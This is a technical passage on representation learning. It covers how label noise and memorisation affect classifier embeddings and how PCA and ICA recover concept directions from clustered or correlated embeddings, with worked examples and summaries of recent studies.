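After the linear terms for orientation and size are subtracted, the classifier's score for colour still contains the remainder, which depends on how extreme orientation and size are but not on their signs. For $\beta = 4$ and independent factors spread evenly from $-1$ to 1, the remainder makes up about 6% of the variance of that score. The error is small here, but perfect linear recovery of colour is no longer guaranteed. The embedding might contain a cleaner version of colour elsewhere, though there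 is no reason to expect one from the loss.

### Memorisation

A real training set usually has one fixed label per photograph, so a car at $t = 0.1$ labelled "left" keeps that label in every training pass. Its neighbours are mostly labelled "right", and the best single score for the whole group is 0.4. A large enough network can instead memorise this photograph and give it a strongly negative score. This lowers the training loss but destroys the gradation, because scores near the boundary then depend on which label each photograph happened to receive.

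Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, measured how memorisation affects the embeddings of new images. They took two classes from each of four image collections, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and redrew between 2.5% and 40% of the labels at random. With two classes, a redrawn label is right half the time, so about 1% to 20% of the labels were wrong. They then trained networks with nine hidden layers of 2,048 units each on these labels.

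They measure memorisation by summing the distances from each training image with a corrupted label to the mean embedding of test images of the same true class. These distances would be small if the network ignored the false labels. They compared memorisation with dilation, the width of the test clusters relative to the distance between them. For cross-entropy, the square root of their dilation measure rose roughly in line with memorisation until memorisation became large. Their explanation is that fitting the random labels forces the network to map similar images to distant points, which makes it worse at embedding similar images consistently.

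They also trained networks with label smoothing, which lowers the target for the given label slightly below 1 and shares the difference among the other classes. With two classes and a smoothing parameter of 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. The points for label smoothing fell on the same line as those for cross-entropy, but at the same noise level the networks memorised less and their test clusters were tighter. On CIFAR-10 with all ten classes and 30% label noise, a ResNet18 reached a test accuracy of 55.3% with smoothing and 52.5% without it.

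To explain the difference, Nguyen and colleagues build a two-class model in which moving the mislabelled images towards the wrong class requires widening the clusters proportionally. They prove that, at low noise levels, the best solution has relatively tighter clusters under label smoothing. The model assumes the linear relation between memorisation and width, so the proof explains only why the two losses end up at different points on that line.

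Label smoothing can reduce memorisation without making the scores more graded. On clean labels, smoothing the targets to 0.95 and 0.05 produces exactly the same expected loss as uniform noise at a rate of 0.05, so the best score again takes only two values, about $\pm 2.9$. Added to the boundary noise of the earlier example, smoothing changes the best scores at $t = 0.1$, 0.5 and 1 from 0.4, 2 and 4 to 0.36, 1.68 and 2.65. The scores stay in the same order, but those far from the boundary are compressed. For recovering the factor, smoothing therefore trades some linearity for protection against memorisation.

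Cluster width is also an ambiguous sign. The perfectly graded score $4t$, with $t$ spread evenly, has a within-class variance one third as large as the variance between the class means. That would count as a very incomplete collapse, although all of the spread is useful information about orientation. A memorising network could have equally wide clusters with no direction inside them that follows a factor. Telling the two apart requires knowing $t$ and trying to predict it from the embedding. Nguyen and colleagues did not do this, and they did not test boundary noise.

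### Right labels first, wrong labels later

How much a network memorises depends on how long it trains. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* for a simplified setting in which gradient descent trains a two-layer convolutional network. Each input has two patches. One contains a fixed signal vector whose sign gives the true class, and the other contains Gaussian noise independent of the class. Each training label is flipped with a constant probability below one half.

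At first the network learns mainly the signal, because it predicts the label in all the correctly labelled examples. By the end of this stage, the network assigns every example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. As training continues, the correctly labelled examples contribute less and less to the gradient, and the mislabelled ones begin to dominate it. The network then fits a constant fraction of the false labels by recognising the random patches in those examples.

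If training stops after the first stage, the test error is close to zero when the patches have enough dimensions. Once the training loss has converged, the test error is at least half the smaller of the two flip probabilities. This lower bound assumes that test inputs reuse the random patches from the training set with some added noise, which Han and colleagues intend as a stand-in for misleading background features. The theorem doesn't establish the same bound for entirely new backgrounds. In an experiment with two CIFAR-10 classes and 20% flipped labels, a VGG network's accuracy on the false labels first dropped, then climbed to 100%, as the theory predicts.

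Their analysis explicitly leaves out errors that depend on the input. It could not easily include boundary noise, because the signal has the same strength in every example and no example is closer to the boundary than another. One remedy that the theory supports is to remove the examples whose loss is above $\log 2$ at the end of the first stage, which include every mislabelled example, and train on the rest. With boundary noise, the same filter would remove the minority labels near the boundary, which are the evidence of how doubtful each image is. All the remaining right-facing cars would have the label "right", so the score would once more have no finite optimum and nothing would require it to be graded.

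### Embeddings trained on random and human errors

Most studies of label noise report only accuracy, but several recent ones also examine the embedding. In *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, Fan and Li (2026) compared random errors with those in CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators. They measured the share of mislabelled training images that lay closer to the average embedding of their labelled class than to that of their true class. The table gives this share for the last block of each network.

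| Network | Random noise, 50% | Human labels, 9% wrong | Human labels, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.7% | 100% | 99.7% |
| WRN-28-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MobileNetV2 | 20.9% | 58.4% | 39.6% |

Three of the four networks moved nearly all the mislabelled images to the wrong class, whether the errors were human or random. Human errors presumably fall more often on ambiguous images, but these networks still memorised them. MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, moved far fewer. Its limited capacity may explain this, though it also differs from the others in ways other than size.

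Fan and Li also trained linear classifiers on frozen features from four depths of each network and averaged their accuracy. For ResNet-34, the average was 74.5% after training on human labels with 9% errors and 68.3% after training on labels with 50% random noise. The gap may come from the amount of noise rather than its kind, so it doesn't show that human errors are less harmful than random ones. The study also didn't measure whether an image's position in the embedding reflects how ambiguous the image is.

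Label noise can change a classifier's embeddings before it changes the predictions. Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random label errors and compared equally large groups of correctly labelled and mislabelled training images. They connected embeddings that lay within a given distance of each other, gradually increased that distance, and added up the range of distances over which each loop of connected points lasted. After 10 epochs the two groups did not differ detectably. After 50 epochs this total was 29% to 37% higher for the mislabelled images, and part of the difference remained after correcting for overall scale. The network still predicted the original label for 71% to 79% of those images and the false label for only 7% to 11%.

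Even when a network's output does not reproduce most of the false labels, its embedding may already have changed to fit them. The loops may not be the important part, because a change in the spread of the classes could account for the result. When Sun and colleagues compared each group with artificial Gaussian clusters of the same covariance, the excess over those clusters did not differ detectably between the groups.

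Sun and colleagues have weaker evidence on label errors near the boundary. In a synthetic task with two Gaussian clusters, they flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels near the boundary. The loop total tended to rise with the flip rate, but the correlation across 140 runs was only 0.33, and the longest-lasting loops contained no more flipped points than expected by chance. In a ResNet-18 experiment, they intended to mislabel the images for which a model's predictions were most uncertain, but they matched the uncertainty scores to the wrong images. The errors were therefore effectively random, and they analyse them as random noise.

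At least one measurement shows little damage to the embedding. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Tezoh and colleagues (2025) tested whether test images that are neighbours in one network's embedding are also neighbours in another's. They trained networks of increasing width on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with and without a moderate share of random labels. In the widest networks, the embeddings from clean and noisy training predicted each other's neighbours almost perfectly. The class scores did not, because the networks trained with noisy labels lost much of the neighbourhood structure between the embedding and the output.

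On this evidence, a very wide network can fit false labels mostly in its last linear layer and leave the embedding nearly unchanged. That would help concept discovery, but Umar and colleagues suggest that these wide embeddings resemble random features, which training has barely shaped. If so, boundary noise would not add much gradation to them either. The result also seems to conflict with the widening clusters that Nguyen and colleagues found in wide networks. This may be because they mostly used embeddings with only as many coordinates as classes, though they saw a similar trend with wider ones. Their networks were also deeper, and they measured cluster width, which is a different quantity from agreement between neighbours. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

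### What decides between gradation and memorisation

Gradation requires the network to treat nearby images alike, so that their conflicting labels average out. If the labels are redrawn in every pass, or if each image appears only once, the network has nothing lasting to memorise and the calculation with $4t$ should be a reasonable guide. Repeated passes over the same wrong labels make this averaging harder, as does enough capacity to tell each image from its neighbours. A smaller network, or more images close to the boundary, should make it easier. In the experiments of Umar and colleagues, networks too small to fit all their training labels had slightly more informative embeddings when trained on noisy labels than on clean ones.

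Early stopping limits memorisation, but the usual stopping rule may not select a model with graded scores. Han and colleagues recommend stopping when validation accuracy peaks. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the score, so scores of 0.4, 2 and 4 give the same accuracy as scores of 3, 3 and 3. Cross-entropy on held-out images does distinguish them if the held-out labels contain the same boundary noise as the training labels, because its expected value is lowest when each score equals the log-odds of the label. Cross-entropy is therefore a better stopping criterion than accuracy for recovering a graded factor, but cleaning the validation labels first would make it a worse one.

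## PCA and ICA on clustered embeddings

Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) compute a matrix $M$ of concept directions from the embeddings of many images, without using labels. PCA uses only the variances and correlations of the embedding's coordinates, whereas ICA also uses the shape of their distribution. Clustering is a feature of that shape, so it can help ICA but not PCA. How much it helps depends on how the clusters are arranged and how many dimensions they fill.

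### PCA

PCA subtracts the mean embedding $\bar e$ from every embedding and computes the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (e_n - \bar e)(e_n - \bar e)^\top.$$

PCA then finds $K$ eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ at right angles to each other. Each is a direction $m$ with $\Sigma m = \lambda m$, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance of the scores $m \cdot e$. The scores for different eigenvectors are always uncorrelated. The eigenvectors form the rows of $M$, sorted from the largest variance to the smallest.

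Leemann and colleagues give conditions under which these scores are the true factors. Suppose that $e = Dz$, where the factors are uncorrelated with unequal, non-zero variances and $D$ is orthonormal, meaning that the encoder stores the factors along perpendicular directions without stretching them. Then any orthonormal $M$ that makes the scores uncorrelated satisfies $Me = PSz$, where each diagonal entry of $S$ is $+1$ or $-1$.

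In their proof, the scores are $Me = MDz = Qz$, where $Q$ is orthonormal because $M$ and $D$ are. If $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of the factors' variances, the scores have covariance $Q \Gamma Q^\top$. This is diagonal only if every row of $Q$ is an eigenvector of $\Gamma$. A diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries all differ has only the coordinate axes as eigenvectors, so each row of $Q$ picks out a single factor.

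All three assumptions are necessary. If the factors are correlated, PCA cannot return them, because its scores are always uncorrelated. PCA also fails if the encoder stores the factors along directions that are not perpendicular, because the directions it returns always are. For example, if the encoder stores colour along $(1, 0)$ and orientation along $(0.6, 0.8)$, a direction whose score does not depend on colour must be perpendicular to $(1, 0)$, which gives $(0, 1)$. One whose score does not depend on orientation must be perpendicular to $(0.6, 0.8)$, which gives $(0.8, -0.6)$. These two directions are not perpendicular, so PCA cannot return both. Cross-entropy gives little reason to expect perpendicular storage, because stretching the embedding need not change the loss.

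PCA can mix attributes of equal variance even when they are independent. Let orientation $z_1$ and colour $z_2$ be independent, each $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability. Their covariance matrix is the identity, so every direction has variance 1 and the principal axes are not unique. In a sample of 1,000 images, the two attributes will typically have almost exactly equal variances and a chance correlation of about 0.03. When the variances are equal, any nonzero correlation, however small, makes the eigenvectors the sum and difference of the attributes. PCA will therefore usually return $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$, the blends with a DCI of 0. Some mixing remains when the variances differ slightly. With variances of 1.1 and 1, a chance covariance of 0.033 still turns the axes by about 17 degrees.

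### What ICA assumes

ICA looks for scores that are statistically independent, which is a stronger requirement than being uncorrelated. In the two-factor example, $e_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $e_2 = z_1 - z_2$ are uncorrelated but not independent, because $e_2$ must be 0 whenever $e_1$ is 2. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) uses the same four points to explain the difference. PCA would leave $e_1$ and $e_2$ unchanged, while ICA would continue to search for independent scores.

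Leemann and colleagues adapt the corresponding theorem from a 1994 result by Comon. It allows $D$ to be any full-rank matrix, but the factors must be independent and have non-zero variance, and at most one may be Gaussian. Under these conditions, if $M$ makes the scores mutually independent, then $Me = PSz$.

The Gaussian distribution matters because of a theorem that Darmois proved in 1953, which Ahuja and colleagues use. If two recovered scores are independent of each other and are both weighted sums of the same independent factors, any factor with a non-zero weight in both must be Gaussian. A colour factor that is not Gaussian can therefore appear in only one of the scores.

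Two Gaussian factors of equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the original axes cannot be recovered from the data. A single Gaussian factor does not cause this problem because there is no second one to rotate it with. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, explain what each assumption contributes. Independence alone does not identify the factors, because many non-linear transformations preserve it. If the mixing is also linear and the factors have unit variance, only a rotation remains undetermined. Allowing at most one Gaussian factor removes that ambiguity.

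ICA therefore requires linear mixing, which Reizinger and colleagues prove for an ideally trained classifier. It also assumes that the underlying attributes are independent in the data. Correlated attributes violate this assumption, and training cannot make them independent.

### Centring, whitening and the search

The first step of ICA is centring, which subtracts the mean embedding. The second is whitening, which uses the eigenvectors $V$ and eigenvalues $\Lambda$ that PCA computes:

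$$\tilde e = V \Lambda^{-1/2} V^\top (e - \bar e).$$

The whitened embeddings have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. If we centre the factors and scale each to variance 1, the whitened embeddings are still a linear mixture of them, $\tilde e = Rz$, with covariance $RR^\top$. Whitening makes this covariance the identity, so $R$ must be orthogonal, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection. ICA therefore does not need the factors to be stored in perpendicular directions, because whitening removes any stretching or slanting in the original mixture.

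Hyvärinen and Oja say that whitening solves about half of the ICA problem, because it makes the mixing matrix orthogonal. A general mixing matrix for $K$ factors has $K^2$ unknowns, while an orthogonal one has $K(K-1)/2$. For an embedding with 512 coordinates, whitening reduces the number of unknowns from 262,144 to 130,816. For two factors, it leaves only one angle to estimate.

Whitening can also amplify noise. If a 512-coordinate embedding of eight classes has nearly collapsed, at most seven directions have much variance, and whitening scales the other 505 up to the same variance. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend discarding the directions with very small eigenvalues first.

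The third step searches for the rotation. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. A direction that blends several factors should therefore have more Gaussian scores than a direction that follows one factor, so ICA looks for the least Gaussian directions. One measure is excess kurtosis, which for a score $y$ with mean 0 and variance 1 is

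$$\text{kurt}(y) = \mathbb{E}[y^4] - 3.$$

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian variable, positive for most distributions with heavy tails and negative for flat or two-peaked ones. Kurtosis-based ICA searches for directions along which it is far from 0, whether positive or negative.

Hyvärinen and Oja's algorithm, FastICA, begins with a random vector $w$ of length 1 and repeats the update

$$w^+ = \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde e \, g(w \cdot \tilde e)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g'(w \cdot \tilde e)\big]\, w, \qquad w \leftarrow \frac{w^+}{\lVert w^+ \rVert}$$

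until $w$ points along the same line as before. The expectations are averages over the images, and $g$ is a fixed function. Choosing $g(u) = u^3$ makes the algorithm search by kurtosis. A common choice is $g(u) = \tanh(u)$, because a few extreme embeddings can distort an estimate of kurtosis. The update approximates Newton's method and needs no step size.

To find further directions, the algorithm runs again from a new starting vector and, after each update, subtracts the parts of $w$ that lie along directions it has already found. This keeps the scores uncorrelated. If the final vectors are the rows of $W$, the concept directions in the original embedding space are the rows of $M = W V \Lambda^{-1/2} V^\top$.

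### Two independent attributes

The example that defeated PCA is now easy to solve. Project the two fair attributes on a direction at angle $\theta$ from the orientation axis, so that $y = z_1\cos\theta + z_2\sin\theta$. For independent variables, kurtosis adds up, with each weight raised to the fourth power. Each attribute has $\mathbb{E}[z^4] = 1$ and therefore an excess kurtosis of $-2$, which gives

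$$\text{kurt}(y) = -2(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta).$$

The table compares this with factors spread evenly over an interval and with Gaussian factors, all of variance 1.

| Angle from the orientation axis | Variance | Kurtosis, two-valued factors | Kurtosis, evenly spread factors | Kurtosis, Gaussian factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | $-2$ | $-1.2$ | 0 |
| 22.5° | 1 | $-1.5$ | $-0.9$ | 0 |
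| 45° | 1 | $-1$ | $-0.6$ | 0 |
| 90° | 1 | $-2$ | $-1.2$ | 0 |

PCA uses only the variance column, which is constant across directions, so it cannot identify the two attributes. ICA finds them at 0 and 90 degrees, unless the factors are Gaussian.

FastICA needs very few steps here. With $g(u) = u^3$ and $w = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ in the factors' coordinates, the update is $w^+ = -2(\cos^3\theta, \sin^3\theta)$. Each step therefore cubes $\tan\theta$, which moves the direction toward one of the factor axes unless it starts at exactly 45 degrees, where it doesn't change. A direction that starts 30 degrees from the orientation axis is 10.9 degrees away after one step, 0.4 after two, and about 0.00002 after three.

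Four tight clusters at the corners of a square can have the same covariance matrix as a round Gaussian cloud, in which case PCA treats the two identically. For ICA, the clusters provide the strongest possible negative-kurtosis signal. A standardized score $y$ has $\mathbb{E}[y^4] \geq (\mathbb{E}[y^2])^2 = 1$, so its excess kurtosis is at least $-2$, and it reaches $-2$ only if it takes two values with equal probability. Hyvärinen and Oja give a similar example, in which the least Gaussian direction separates clusters that the first principal component merges.

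The clusters need not be points. If Gaussian noise inside the clusters adds a tenth of the variance between them, the excess kurtosis along an attribute is still $-1.65$. Rare attributes can be a bigger problem. An attribute present in a share $p$ of the images has an excess kurtosis of $1/(p(1-p)) - 6$, which is 0 when $p$ is about 21%. Attributes that apply to a fifth of the images are ordinary, although Hyvärinen and Oja consider non-Gaussian variables with zero kurtosis very rare. Using tanh helps only a little, since its signal for such an attribute is about an eighth of its signal for one present in half the images.

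Boundary noise can also prevent ICA from recovering the attributes. Suppose orientation and colour are both Gaussian, and the embedding has two dimensions. If training makes the embedding encode only which side of each boundary an image is on, the scores are two-valued and ICA can find both attributes, but not their magnitudes. With the logistic boundary noise described earlier, an ideal classifier's scores are proportional to the factors. The embedding then contains more information, but ICA cannot unmix it because its distribution is Gaussian. ICA can still unmix evenly spread factors under this noise, because their kurtosis of $-1.2$ makes them sufficiently non-Gaussian.

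### Eight equally spaced classes

The four clusters above lie at the corners of a square, but under complete neural collapse in a wide enough embedding, the four class means are equally spaced and form a tetrahedron. Four classes can be split into two pairs in three ways: by colour, by orientation, or by grouping red-right with blue-left and red-left with blue-right. The third split pairs opposite corners of the square, and no direction in the square gives one score to one pair and a different score to the other. The tetrahedron does have such a direction, so all three splits have a kurtosis of $-2$ and ICA has no basis for favouring colour or orientation over the third.

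With three binary attributes, such as colour, orientation and size, there are eight classes, and the ambiguity is much worse. Equally spaced means of eight classes form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a tetrahedron, which fills seven dimensions. Let $u_c$ be the whitened mean of class $c$, with equally many images per class. Each $u_c$ has a squared length of 7, and any two have a dot product of $-1$. Now assign to each class any number $a_c$, as long as the eight numbers add up to 0, and take the direction

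$$m = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{c=1}^{8} a_c u_c.$$

The score of class $c$ is then $(7a_c - \sum_{c' \neq c} a_{c'})/8 = (7a_c + a_c)/8 = a_c$. A linear direction can therefore produce any assignment, including any split of the classes into two groups.

| Sizes of the two groups | Number of splits | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 35 | $-2$ |
| 3 and 5 | 56 | $-1.73$ |
| 2 and 6 | 28 | $-0.67$ |
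| 1 and 7 | 8 | 3.14 |

Only three of the 35 balanced splits are colour, orientation and size, so a balanced split picked at random has a 9% chance of being one of them. Requiring three independent splits at once doesn't single them out either. Any matching of the eight classes to the corners of a cube gives three balanced, independent splits, because each combination of sides contains exactly one class. There are $8! = 40{,}320$ ways to place the classes on the corners. Reordering the three splits and swapping the two sides of any of them gives 48 versions of the same set, which leaves $40{,}320 / 48 = 840$ different sets. One is the human set of colour, orientation and size, and another keeps colour and size but replaces orientation with whether colour and orientation match.

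The ICA theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes independent sources and the simplex violates that assumption. A seven-dimensional simplex is a linear mixture of seven quantities, namely the three attributes, their three pairwise products and the product of all three, and these are not mutually independent. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that when the model behind ICA does not hold, the algorithm returns the least Gaussian directions. On the simplex, these might not be balanced splits. A direction that separates one class from the other seven has a kurtosis of 3.14, which is further from 0 than the $-2$ of a balanced split, and the two rank in the same order under tanh. A search for the least Gaussian direction can therefore return a detector for a single class.

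A different algorithm would not help if it used only the embeddings' distribution. Swapping any two classes of a simplex is a reflection that leaves the set of points unchanged, so the distribution cannot show that red-left and red-right are related. Choosing among the 840 readings requires other information, such as concept labels, the images, or similarities between classes that remain in the embedding when collapse is incomplete.

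Finding the same directions in several training runs is weak evidence that they are the right ones. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a representation that is the same across runs and one that matches the true factors. It proves that if two runs agree up to a linear map with an error of at most $\epsilon$, whitening and ICA make them agree up to order and sign with an error of at most $K_1\epsilon + K_2\epsilon^2$. The constants depend on the covariance of the embeddings and the measure of non-Gaussianity. Matching the true factors requires further assumptions about how the data were generated. On a perfect simplex, even agreement between runs is doubtful because many sets of directions are equally good. If unequal class sizes, or something else unrelated to the attributes, favor one of these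 sets, the runs could agree on the wrong directions.

### How wide the embedding should be

In a three-dimensional embedding with the eight class means at the corners $(\pm 1, \pm 1, \pm 1)$ of a cube, the projection onto a unit vector $w$ has kurtosis $-2(w_1^4 + w_2^4 + w_3^4)$. This equals $-2$ only when $w$ lies along one of the three axes. The other 32 ways of splitting the classes into two groups of four no longer have a direction along which the class means take only two values. If the axes are colour, orientation and size, ICA recovers all three.

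A narrow embedding can therefore make concepts easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee a cube or the right arrangement of classes on it. Even labels that are always correct don't indicate which classes are similar, so an encoder could put red-left next to blue-right and classify just as well. ICA would then find three unique directions that match no human attribute. Training also might not produce a cube, because eight points on a sphere can be further apart if one face of the cube turns by 45 degrees. After that turn, only one balanced split of the classes still corresponds to a two-valued direction.

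Boundary noise addresses both problems, at least in theory. The rectangle of ideal class vectors derived earlier for two attributes becomes a box for three, with similar classes next to each other. The part of the embedding that affects the output then has three dimensions, even if the embedding has hundreds. So the width that matters is the number of dimensions that the class means span. Applying PCA to the means gives three non-zero eigenvalues for a box and seven equal ones for a simplex of eight classes. PCA is a useful first step for ICA when the means form a box, because keeping the three leading directions removes the rest of the embedding, but with a simplex it gives no reason to choose any three directions over the others.

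The embedding can also be too narrow. Zhou and Klindt predict that the encoding is then non-linear, which linear ICA cannot undo. For three attributes that all affect the label, the best width is three. Ordinary classifiers are far wider and usually have ample room for a simplex.

### Ordinary training followed by ICA

Ahuja and colleagues tested supervised training combined with ICA in a setting where the width was right. They call this method ERM-ICA. ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, the usual training to reduce the average loss.

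Their inputs are a non-linear invertible function of $d$ independent, non-Gaussian factors $z$. Each input has one label for each of $k$ tasks. In regression, the labels are weighted sums of the factors, $\Gamma z$, plus noise. In classification, they are separate yes-or-no answers, and answer $i$ is yes with probability $\sigma((\Gamma z)_i)$. This is the logistic form of label noise again, applied to $k$ binary questions instead of one choice among many classes.

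The theorem assumes as many tasks as factors, $k = d$. The matrix $\Gamma$ and the last layer's weight matrix, $U$, must both be invertible, and the network must be able to represent the true solution. When the network reaches the lowest possible loss, $Ue = \Gamma z$, so $e = U^{-1}\Gamma z$. The embedding $e$ is then an invertible linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian factors, which ICA recovers up to order and scale. The same argument applies to classification because equal probabilities imply equal scores.

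Ahuja and colleagues also prove a result for a single task, but for a different procedure that forces the embedding's coordinates to be independent and identically distributed during training. The result requires strong assumptions, for instance that the logarithm of each factor's density is a polynomial whose degree grows with the number of factors. They leave the theory of ERM-ICA with a single task to future work.

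The experiments used 16, 24 or 50 independent factors, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the embedding had as many coordinates as there were factors. The number of tasks was about half, about three quarters or all of the number of factors, for example 8, 12 or 16 tasks with 16 factors. Each training set had 5,000 examples. Ahuja and colleagues computed the MCC between the true factors and the embedding in three forms: raw, after PCA and after ICA.

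For regression, ICA gave a clearly higher MCC than the raw embedding or PCA at all three sizes, even with half as many tasks as factors, where the theorem offers no guarantee. For classification, the gains were smaller, and ICA brought no improvement with 24 factors and 12 tasks or with 50 factors. The three versions predicted the labels about equally well in every setting, so label accuracy did not show which version had separated the factors.

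The design of the comparison favours ICA over PCA. The factors take two values with equal probability, which gives them the lowest possible kurtosis and suits ICA. They also all have the same variance, so PCA could not be expected to identify them even with a perfect encoder. Comparing regression with classification is more informative, because both used the same kind of factors.

Ahuja and colleagues attribute the weaker classification results to training, which reached the best possible predictor in regression but not in classification. This is plausible because the theorem requires $Ue = \Gamma z$ to hold exactly. ICA also worked on 50 factors in regression with the same number of examples, so neither the number of factors nor the sample size alone can explain the failure.

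The label probabilities may have made that optimum harder to reach. For classification, Ahuja and colleagues drew the entries of $\Gamma$ from a wider distribution, because otherwise even an ideal classifier would have had low accuracy. Larger entries push most of the probabilities close to 0 or 1, where large changes in the score barely affect the loss. The scores also tend to grow with the number of factors, which would fit the lack of gain at 50. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with several scales of $\Gamma$ and checking how linear the embedding is before applying ICA.

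## Correlated attributes

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. Because of correlations like this, the encoder may lose the distinction between two attributes, or it may preserve the distinction but the recovery method may still return blends of the two. A better recovery method can help only in the second case.

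### What the encoder can lose

An encoder may merge two correlated attributes because one predicts the label almost as well as both together. In the extreme case, it stores only $e = z_1 + z_2$, where $z_1$ is orientation and $z_2$ is colour, as before. Red objects facing left and blue objects facing right then all have the embedding 0, and nothing computed from the embedding can separate the two groups.

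A classifier that relies on a correlated attribute can still encode the intended concept. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They added a timestamp to 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others, then trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair. Accuracy was poor when they put the timestamp on every test image, so the network had partly relied on it. Accuracy was better on test images without timestamps, which suggests that the network still encoded information about hair.

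With some labelled images, one can check which kind of damage has occurred by training a flexible predictor to tell red from blue using the embeddings of left-facing objects only. If it works, and works for right-facing objects too, the encoder has kept colour. Pooling all the images would be misleading because, at a correlation of 0.9, a predictor given only the orientation predicts the colour correctly 95% of the time.

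Correlation also makes some combinations rare. Let both attributes be $-1$ or $+1$ equally often, with correlation $\rho$. Red-right and blue-left each make up $(1+\rho)/4$ of the images, and red-left and blue-right each make up $(1-\rho)/4$. At $\rho = 0.9$, that is 47.5% and 2.5%. The even spread of class means under neural collapse assumes classes of equal size. When the imbalance is extreme, the rare classes can become indistinguishable. *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this effect, called minority collapse, to a 2021 study by Fang and others. Here the rare classes are the only ones in which colour and orientation disagree. If their means merge, the encoder can no longer tell apart the only images that distinguish the two attributes, though a ratio of 19 to 1 may not be extreme enough for this to happen.

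Ma and colleagues study classifiers that give an image several tags, with one cross-entropy term per tag. They use the simplified model in which each training embedding can take any value. At the optimum, all images with the same set of tags $S$ share one embedding, which for sets of two or more tags is

$$h_S = C_m \sum_{k \in S} w_k.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight vector of tag $k$, and $C_m$ depends only on the number of tags. (The paper's sum includes weights based on how often each tag occurs alone, but they cancel under its definitions.) Replacing the tag "beard" with "hat" therefore shifts the embedding by the same vector whatever the other tag is. This is much better for finding concepts than the equally spaced means that result from giving every combination its own class. The theorem doesn't strictly cover tags that exclude each other, as when each image has one colour and one orientation,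 because it requires every contrast between tags to vary in the data.

They measure that variation with a number $\kappa_m$. Let $y$ be an image's list of tags, written as zeros and ones. Then $\kappa_m$ is the minimum, over all vectors $x$ of length 1 whose entries add up to 0, of the average of $(x \cdot y)^2$ across images with $m$ tags. Choosing an $x$ that contrasts two tags shows that $\kappa_m$ is at most half the share of these images with exactly one of the two. If beards and neckties always occurred together, $\kappa_m$ would be 0. A small $\kappa_m$ weakens their lower bound on the loss, but a weak bound doesn't prove that the class means have merged.

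Ma and colleagues varied how often tags occurred alone, not how strongly they were correlated. They overlaid pairs of digits or small photographs to make two-tag images, then kept only 20% or 10% of the single-tag images for five of the ten classes. This made the class vectors in a ResNet18 less evenly arranged, and the effect was larger at 10%. They also report that dividing each weight vector by the square root of its class count makes the vectors fit the even arrangement better, citing a drop in mismatch from 36.14 to 0.116. But the division also shrinks the vectors. Relative to the size of the fitted arrangement, the mismatch rises from 29% to 69%, so this test doesn't support the proposed scaling.

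### Two correlated attributes under PCA and ICA

Now suppose the encoder has kept both attributes, $e = Dz$ with $D$ invertible. If $D$ is also orthonormal, PCA sees the covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

in suitable coordinates. Its eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the attributes, with variances $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$. For independent attributes, PCA returned these blends because of chance correlations. Here it returns them for any non-zero $\rho$, and more data only makes the result more certain.

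ICA whitens the embeddings first. The whitened sum and difference are

$$s = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}, \qquad d = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}},$$

and the attributes in these coordinates are

$$z_1 = \sqrt{\tfrac{1+\rho}{2}}\, s + \sqrt{\tfrac{1-\rho}{2}}\, d, \qquad z_2 = \sqrt{\tfrac{1+\rho}{2}}\, s - \sqrt{\tfrac{1-\rho}{2}}\, d.$$

After whitening, the cosine of the angle between the two attributes' true directions is $(1+\rho)/2 - (1-\rho)/2 = \rho$, so at $\rho = 0.5$ they are 60 degrees apart. ICA cannot return both attributes because it requires uncorrelated scores, which in the whitened space means directions 90 degrees apart.

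What it returns depends on the search. One of $s$ and $d$ is always 0, because the attributes either agree or disagree, so a direction at angle $\theta$ from $s$ has excess kurtosis

$$\text{kurt}(\theta) = \frac{2\cos^4\theta}{1+\rho} + \frac{2\sin^4\theta}{1-\rho} - 3.$$

The excess kurtosis reaches its minimum of $-2$ exactly at the two attributes, whatever their correlation. If $\rho$ is below 0.6, a search that takes one direction at a time and picks the kurtosis with the largest absolute value therefore recovers one attribute exactly. The next direction must be perpendicular to the first, which at $\rho = 0.5$ puts it 30 degrees from the other attribute. If the search finds orientation first, the second score is proportional to $z_2 - 0.5z_1$, which is colour minus half of orientation. If $\rho$ is above 0.6, the difference between the attributes has an excess kurtosis of more than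 2, so the search finds the difference first and the sum second.

A search for both directions together can maximise the sum of their squared kurtoses. For a perpendicular pair at angles $\theta$ and $\theta + 90°$, with $v = \cos^2 2\theta$, that sum is

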